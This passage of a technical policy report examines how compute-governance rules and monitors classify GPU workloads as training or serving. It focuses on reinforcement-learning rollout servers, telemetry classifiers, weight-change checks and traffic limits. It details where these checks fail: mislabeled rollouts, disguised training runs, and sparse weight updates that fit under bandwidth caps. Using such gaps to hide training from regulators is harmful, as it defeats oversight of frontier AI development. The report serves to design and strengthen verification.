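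Scher and colleagues set a low monitoring threshold of 10²² operations, which they estimate 16 H100s would reach in about a week. That is right if the GPUs run at their full rated 16-bit speed. At 40 percent of that speed, which is typical for training, they would take 18 days. If they only generated rollouts, each at the 77 trillion operations per second of the earlier example, they would take 94 days. So even when a threshold in operations covers rollout pools, it limits them only loosely.

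The draft would also give the treaty organization's staff access to the training data of monitored runs, with restrictions to protect sensitive content. In reinforcement learning, that data includes rollouts. Finding a pool's output in the training data would be much better evidence of the pool's purpose than the name of its inference engine.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that a fine-tuned model's training compute include the original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of any data used in the fine-tuning. Rollouts fit that description if reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning. For a distilled model, Aguirre also includes the compute that trained the larger model, which the Commission's definition leaves out.

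Aguirre's separate limit on inference speed, 10²⁰ operations per second, equals the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. If an operator mislabeled rollouts as inference, the rollouts would still count toward this limit.

### Sorting by software is a practice of providers

These laws depend on operations, chip capacity or, for recommender systems, function. None of them sorts jobs by declared software. Cluster operators currently sort jobs that way for their own purposes, and someone might also do it to enforce a rule.

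NVIDIA's Run:ai, a program for managing GPU clusters, comes close to classifying workloads by their software. NVIDIA's *Monitor Workloads by Category* describes three categories: build, train and deploy. Run:ai assigns each job a default category based on the format in which a user submits it. The formats include "distributed training", "Hugging Face inference", "PyTorchJob" and "RayCluster", several of which include the software's name. Administrators use the categories to filter jobs on a dashboard and can change the category for any format.

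This is adequate for seeing roughly how a company uses its GPUs, but it would be poor legal evidence because the default category depends on the job's format, not on what the job does. For example, a Ray cluster running a chat service and another running reinforcement learning would start with the same category. If the reinforcement-learning cluster held a rollout pool and a trainer, one label would have to cover both.

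### One operator under three rules

Suppose a company post-trains a 32-billion-parameter model while it serves customers with an earlier version. It runs three jobs on H100s and answers every question about them honestly:

- The rollout pool has 500 GPUs and runs vLLM.
- The trainer pool has 300 GPUs and runs Megatron-LM.
- The customer service has 1,000 GPUs and runs vLLM. It also loads PEFT, because some customers use adapters that they trained earlier.

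The speeds are those of the earlier worked example, and for simplicity the service is always busy. Now consider three rules:

- By library: a job is training if its declared software includes Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed or PEFT, and serving otherwise.
- By job purpose: the operator states what each job is for.
- By pipeline: every job that helps to produce a trained model is training.

| Job | Operations in 30 days | By library | By job purpose | By pipeline |
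|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout pool | 1 × 10²³ | Serving | Depends on the wording | Training |
| Trainer pool | 3 × 10²³ | Training | Training | Training |
| Customer service | 2 × 10²³ | Training | Serving | Serving |
| Total counted as training | | 5 × 10²³ | 3 or 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ |

The library rule misclassifies two of the three jobs. The errors partly cancel, so its count of training GPUs is only a quarter too high, but 1,000 of those 1,300 GPUs are serving customers.

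A better list of libraries would not solve the problem. Removing PEFT from the list would classify the customer service correctly but leave the rollout pool misclassified as serving. Adding vLLM would classify the rollout pool correctly, but every chat service that uses vLLM would then be misclassified as training. Without adapters, the rollout pool and the customer service could have the same libraries, so no list of libraries could distinguish them.

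Whether rollouts count as training under the job-purpose rule depends on the wording of the form. An operator can truthfully answer that the rollout pool doesn't update a model's weights, but if the question is what the output is for, the answer is training. A regulator that wants rollouts to count could add a question, such as whether anyone will use the job's output to train a model. The operator may not know the answer when the job starts, since a company can decide months later to train on stored text.

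The pipeline rule counts what the definition of training is meant to cover, but it also needs a limit. If the company began to train on its customers' conversations, as Cursor does with some of its users, the rule would need to specify whether to count every conversation or only those used in training. The Commission's treatment of discarded samples suggests counting more than the conversations selected for training, though a company generates these answers mainly to serve its customers.

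### What each error costs

When a record lists rollouts as serving, training looks smaller than it is. In the example, the regulator would miss a quarter of the pipeline's operations and 500 of its 800 GPUs. The rollout pool could also go unmonitored under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because running an existing model is not itself a modification.

The opposite error, mistaking a customer-facing service for a large training run, burdens people who have trained nothing. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could withhold compute from a developer who has not met the requirements for such a run, so a provider that made this mistake could interrupt the service. Under a treaty that opened training data to inspectors, the same mistake could expose customers' conversations.

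Which error is worse depends on the rule. Some false alarms are tolerable under a reporting requirement because a company can correct them with a letter. Enforcing a ban by cutting off compute requires much stronger evidence.

### When total compute settles the question

One reply is that many of these errors make no difference. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total compute is an upper limit on any single workload. If the total is below a rule's threshold, the provider doesn't need to know how the customer used it.

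This works for many customers. The company in the example performs 6 × 10²³ operations a month on all its GPUs, or about 7 × 10²⁴ a year. If it had started from nothing a year ago and used no other machines, its model could not have reached the European threshold of 10²⁵, no matter how its jobs were labeled. It would need about 14 years to reach California's 10²⁶.

The reply fails if the company started with someone else's model. California counts the original training run and later modifications, and the Commission tells developers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build on. Under these rules, a year of modest post-training could take a model over the threshold. The provider's records would cover only the post-training, so they could not be used to put an upper limit on the model's total compute.

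It also fails for large services. At 77 trillion operations per second, an H100 performs about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations a year, so a service with 42,000 of them would pass 10²⁶ operations in a year without training anything. Total compute can't rule out training for a customer of that size, so the provider has to find out what the GPUs were used for.

Low thresholds leave less room for error. Under a post-training limit of 10²³ operations, the company in the example would reach the limit after seven and a half days if rollouts count and after ten if they don't. Between those points, the run's legality would depend on how the rollout pool was labeled. California's lawmakers have already considered that today's threshold may be too high. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the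 future and that further legislation may be necessary.

A pipeline can also span several providers, as Composer 2's did, and the whole run can then exceed any single provider's total. This matters less under the European and Californian rules, because they require the developer to do the counting. A rule that relied only on reports from compute providers would need some way to link the separate sets of machines to the same run.

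## Other grounds for classifying a workload

Heim and colleagues list ten attributes of a job that a cloud provider might observe, and software libraries are not among them. They say providers already collect six: the hardware a customer requests, the hours of use, power draw, network traffic between servers, traffic within servers, and how busy the processors and their memory are. The other four are counts of operations in each number format, changes to the weights in memory, training settings, and the training dataset.

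A rule could use some of these other grounds instead of library names, or use them to check what an operator declares. The table compares five approaches. Here, a mixed-use GPU is one that serves users and also contributes to training, as in ROSE or DeltaServe.

| Approach | What it observes | Rollout server | Mixed-use GPU | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared pipeline | Where a job's output goes and where its weights come from | Part of training | The operator has to divide the GPU's time between uses | Keeping track of data across teams and companies |
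| Total compute | Chips, hours and speed | Counts like any other job | Counts like any other GPU | Burdens large services that train nothing |
| Weight changes | Whether the weights in memory change | Changes every few minutes | Needs a separate check for each model and adapter | Access to GPU memory |
| Hardware telemetry | Power, memory use and similar signals | Probably looks like inference | May look like either | Access to the machine's readings |
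| Traffic limits | Data entering and leaving a group of GPUs | Can stay under the limit if updates are small | Same as a rollout server | Rebuilding the data center's network |

### Declaring the pipeline

Two flows of data connect a rollout server to a trainer, as Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, describe them. Samples go to the trainer, and updated weights come back. A declaration form could ask about each flow, without mentioning software:

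| Job | Does its output go to a trainer? | Does it receive weights from a training run in progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout server | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher model or synthetic-data generator | Yes | No |
| Evaluation during training | No | Yes |
| Cursor's service for users whose sessions it trains on | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary chat service | No | No |

A "yes" to either question would place the job in a training pipeline. The words "in progress" are necessary because every chat service received its weights from a trainer at some point. The answers also separate evaluations from rollouts, which is useful under a rule like the European one that excludes evaluations from the compute total.

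For a GPU running ROSE, the operator would make two entries, one for the users' model and one for the rollout model, and estimate how much time each takes. GPU time is harder to divide with DeltaServe because the same forward pass can process both users' requests and training samples, but the operator could count the tokens of each.

The form reveals no prompts, code or weights, but it shows how much computing a company devotes to a project and which suppliers it uses. Most of the effort goes into tracing data. If a company decides in June to train on text it generated in January, it has to amend an old declaration. When two companies share a pipeline, as Cursor and Fireworks did, a regulator has to match their entries.

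An honest company may also forget to declare a job, especially if a different team runs it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to notice such gaps. Each workload record includes the GPU-hours used, and an inspector compares their sum with the number of chips the operator owns multiplied by how long they ran. The company in the previous section ran 1,800 GPUs for 30 days, or 1,296,000 GPU-hours. If it declares the trainer and the customer service but forgets the 500-GPU rollout pool, the declared total will be 360,000 GPU-hours too low.

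*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar registry and suggests that inspectors rerun some of the declared work in a data center both sides trust. Rerunning the work is a much stronger check, but it gives that data center access to the company's models and data.

### Counting compute without assigning a type

A rule could also classify a workload by its total number of operations alone. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe two ways to do it. A provider can estimate the operations from billing records, much as in the European Commission's hardware formula, or measure what the chips did, for example with the operation counters built into many processors.

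The billing method is inaccurate for rollouts. If a provider assumed 40 percent utilization for all 1,800 GPUs in the example, it would estimate 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. The true figure is about 6 × 10²³, a third as much, because 1,500 of the GPUs only generate text and run at about 8 percent. Counters would correct this, but Heim and colleagues note that providers don't usually monitor individual customers so closely and would have to disclose such monitoring in their terms of service.

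The rule is simple, but it does not distinguish between uses. The 1,000 GPUs that answer customers add as much to the total as 1,000 GPUs that generate rollouts at the same speed, so mixed-use GPUs cause no difficulty. This suits a rule about capacity, such as the US rule on remote access to chips. Under a restriction that covers only training, the total can rule out a violation only for small customers.

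### Checking whether the weights change

Training changes weights by definition, so a monitor could look for changes to them. Heim and colleagues reason that weights and intermediate results are usually the only large blocks of data in a GPU's memory, and that a monitor should be able to detect when a job writes to the block that holds the weights. In 2024 they rated this method "not currently possible".

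This test would detect rollout servers and evolution strategies running inside vLLM, which a test for backward passes would miss. It would not detect teacher models or synthetic-data generators, because their weights stay fixed.

A monitor would have to compare weight values and not just detect writes, because weights are also written when no training is happening. An engine that wakes from vLLM's level 1 sleep writes its old weights back into GPU memory, and a server that switches to another customer's model replaces all of its weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less than switching models does, and Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain why in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. The bfloat16 format can't record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by about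 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate, one update moves it by about 0.000003, so the change takes about 26 updates in the same direction, which add up in a 32-bit copy that the trainer keeps.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues measured the result when training a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO:

| Copy of the weights | Values that change per update |
|---|---|
| Trainer's 32-bit copy | 99.5% |
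| 16-bit copy (bfloat16) for the rollout server | 0.6% |
| 8-bit copy | 0.07% |

The changed values were spread across about 94 percent of the model's weight arrays. An operator could therefore report a checksum for each array, a short code computed from the data that almost certainly changes if any value does. Most of the checksums would change every few minutes on a rollout server, while on a chat service they would stay the same until the next release. They would reveal almost nothing about the weights themselves. With ROSE or DeltaServe, the operator would need separate checksums for each model and adapter, because the weights that serve users may stay fixed while others on the same GPU change.

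A willing operator could make such a report now, and vLLM can already show which version of the weights it last received. An outside observer still seems to have no working tool. Scher and Thiergart rated on-chip logging of weights as moderately feasible and one to five years away. They also discuss a secure processor attached to the AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) derives signals of activity from a GPU's memory, even on machines the observer doesn't control. These signals show how heavily the GPU is working, not whether a model's weights have changed.

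An inspector could test for unchanged weights indirectly by recomputing some of a server's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the term "inference verification" for confirming that a particular model produced a given text. Rounding differences used to make exact matches difficult, but Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that an auditor with the right information can reproduce the output of engines such as vLLM to the last bit, even on a different model of NVIDIA GPU. If answers from a whole month matched the declared weights, the model probably did not change during that month. Answers from a rollout server would stop matching after a weight update unless the inspector also had the new weights. This is the most intrusive of these checks, because the inspector needs the model's weights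 and the text of users' requests.

### Hardware telemetry

Many providers can read basic measurements from a GPU without seeing what it computes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well these measurements identify training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and read nine values once a second: processor use, memory activity, memory occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the connection to the host computer.

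The researchers divided the recordings into short windows and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. With 30-second windows, it was 98.2 percent accurate at detecting whether a GPU was training a model. It identified 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly labeled 3.1 percent of the others as training. These figures include runs that the researchers had deliberately disguised. When they used only ordinary jobs and tested the classifier on a type of job absent from its training data, accuracy averaged 97.6 percent.

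That is accurate enough to be useful, but a provider would have to allow for the errors. At a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent, the classifier would mislabel about 31 of a service's 1,000 GPUs as training in any given window. A provider could wait for the same label in many consecutive windows, which would help with random errors but not if the classifier consistently misclassified one kind of service. Rahman and Tajdari name serving many users at once as a gap in their data.

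The data also appear to contain no reinforcement learning. The training runs that Rahman and Tajdari list are supervised training, multi-GPU training, LoRA fine-tuning and the disguised runs. The inference runs cover language models, image classification, speech recognition and image generation.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would probably label a rollout server as inference. The readings reflect the work a GPU does, and a rollout server does the same work as a chat service. It is part of training because of where its output goes, which has no effect on power or temperature. In the GLM-5.1 test, such a classifier would presumably label 128 GPUs as training and 128 as inference, and both labels would correctly describe the computation.

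The training loop might still leave traces in a rollout server's load, which may fall toward the end of each batch and pause during weight updates. But the median step in the GLM-5.2 run took 263 seconds, far longer than a 30-second window and longer than the 120-second maximum Rahman and Tajdari tried. A classifier trained on labeled rollout servers, with windows of perhaps half an hour, might learn to recognize the cycle.

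Colocated jobs should be easier to recognize because each GPU alternates between generation and training. In the earlier example of a 32-billion-parameter model, generation took 63 percent of the GPU time, so most windows would look like inference. A rule could still count a job as training if any sustained part of it looked like training. With DeltaServe, the backward pass can run while the engine generates tokens for users, so it is hard to predict how the workload would be classified without testing.

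The scoring stage could produce the opposite error. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 setups that did no training and found that 35.3 percent had an arithmetic intensity (the number of operations per byte read from memory) within training's range. In many of these, a language model was reading a prompt. A reference model that scores finished rollouts also reads many tokens in parallel, so by this measure it could look more like training than the rollout server does. Because the ranges overlap, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on how the signals vary over time.

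#### Measuring the current from outside

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 GPU and recorded its current ten million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The optimizer step distinguished training most clearly, because the GPU mainly moves data through memory during that step and its current becomes quieter.

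A rollout server never runs an optimizer step, and even a reinforcement-learning trainer may run one only rarely. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained a complete optimizer step, but a trainer that updates once in 263 seconds would show one in only about 2 percent of five-second recordings. In the rest, the classifier would have to recognize the trainer by its backward passes.

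The same signal can also be used to check whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200 while it was generating tokens, reading prompts and idle, and built a detector from those three activities alone. The detector flagged all the ordinary training in the development data. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of token generation and 0.1 percent of idle time. These are good results, but they come from one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters.

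An alarm means that the GPU did something undeclared, which need not be training. The check also flagged scientific-style calculations, and training runs that discarded every update and so changed no weights. It would probably accept rollouts as declared token generation. The operator has to provide a recording of every permitted activity. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the check flagged all of it. Recordings from a single day also worked poorly. In one trial that used them, the check flagged 29 percent of token generation on other days.

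Mixed pipelines pose a further difficulty for measurements of a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a data center with one dominant workload, either training or inference, and some smaller training jobs in the background. A building that divides its GPUs evenly between rollouts and a trainer has no dominant workload, so it doesn't match this setup.

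These methods intrude relatively little on privacy, since none of them involves reading code, prompts or weights. Software readings add almost no load to the GPU, but Heim and colleagues note that a provider may find them hard to collect when a customer rents a whole machine and runs all its own software. An external probe avoids that problem but requires physical access to every GPU.

### Limiting traffic between groups of GPUs

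A rule could restrict what the hardware can do and let the operator choose the software. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data center into pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model, and limiting the data that can enter or leave each pod. Text needs very little bandwidth, whereas GPUs training a large model together constantly exchange gradients and intermediate results.

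The example pod has 72 GPUs and a limit of 1 gigabit per second in each direction, or 125 megabytes per second, averaged over a minute. Lucid Computing estimates that a fully loaded pod would need about 2 megabytes per second to receive text and 30 to 60 to receive requests with many images. Pre-training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as much GPU time under these restrictions. The company produced these estimates with an AI research tool and has not yet built or tested the system.

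Reinforcement learning puts far less data on the network than pre-training does. The step of 512 rollouts in the earlier example produced 4.19 million tokens. At 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its log-probability, that is about 34 megabytes, which would take about a quarter of a second at the limit. Full weight updates are much larger, and *RollArt* likewise found that they, and not the rollouts, need high bandwidth. But only the changed values have to travel. Miahi and Belilovsky reduced an update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and Hu, Zhao and colleagues made updates 60 to 101 times smaller for models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. Applying these ratios to the proposed limit gives:

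| Model | Full update | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Changes only | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 0.14 GB | 1 second |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 1.4 to 2.3 GB | 11 to 19 seconds |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 3 hours | 13 to 22 GB | 2 to 3 minutes |

With a step of 263 seconds, every update could arrive in time, even for the largest of these models. Developers already send updates this way for ordinary engineering reasons, as Cursor did with Composer 2 and the ROSE researchers did between data centers. Miahi and Belilovsky, who also ran the method over the public internet, estimate that a 7-billion-parameter run can keep its GPUs 90 percent busy over a connection of about 0.2 gigabits per second, a fifth of the proposed limit. The bandwidth limit alone would therefore do little to distinguish rollout servers from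 chat services.

A colocated job may not need the connection, because the training state of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.12 terabytes and the example pod has 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory. Lucid Computing says it does not claim that the design prevents fine-tuning or reinforcement learning inside one pod.

A much lower limit would slow the updates, but it would also affect users. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 125 kilobytes per second per pod, a thousandth of Lucid Computing's figure. At that rate, the changes to a 70-billion-parameter model would take three to five hours to arrive. But a busy 72-GPU pod could need about 14 times that bandwidth just to receive text.

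Another part of Lucid Computing's design does more to separate the two. Pods may accept only inference requests, which a router assigns to them at random. A rollout server that followed this rule could not receive weight updates, however small. The rule would also burden ordinary services, because web searches and code execution would have to run outside the pods, and developers would need to reorganize many of their agents. Inspectors would also have to check the machines for undeclared network connections.

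Operators still need to install new models. Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading a large Llama model at the limit in their example would take about 75 days, so they suggest occasionally opening a faster connection. With a monthly connection, a chat service could install its next release, but a rollout server that needs new weights every few minutes could not work. Cursor's service for users, which can receive new weights every five hours, would also have to wait for the next monthly connection.
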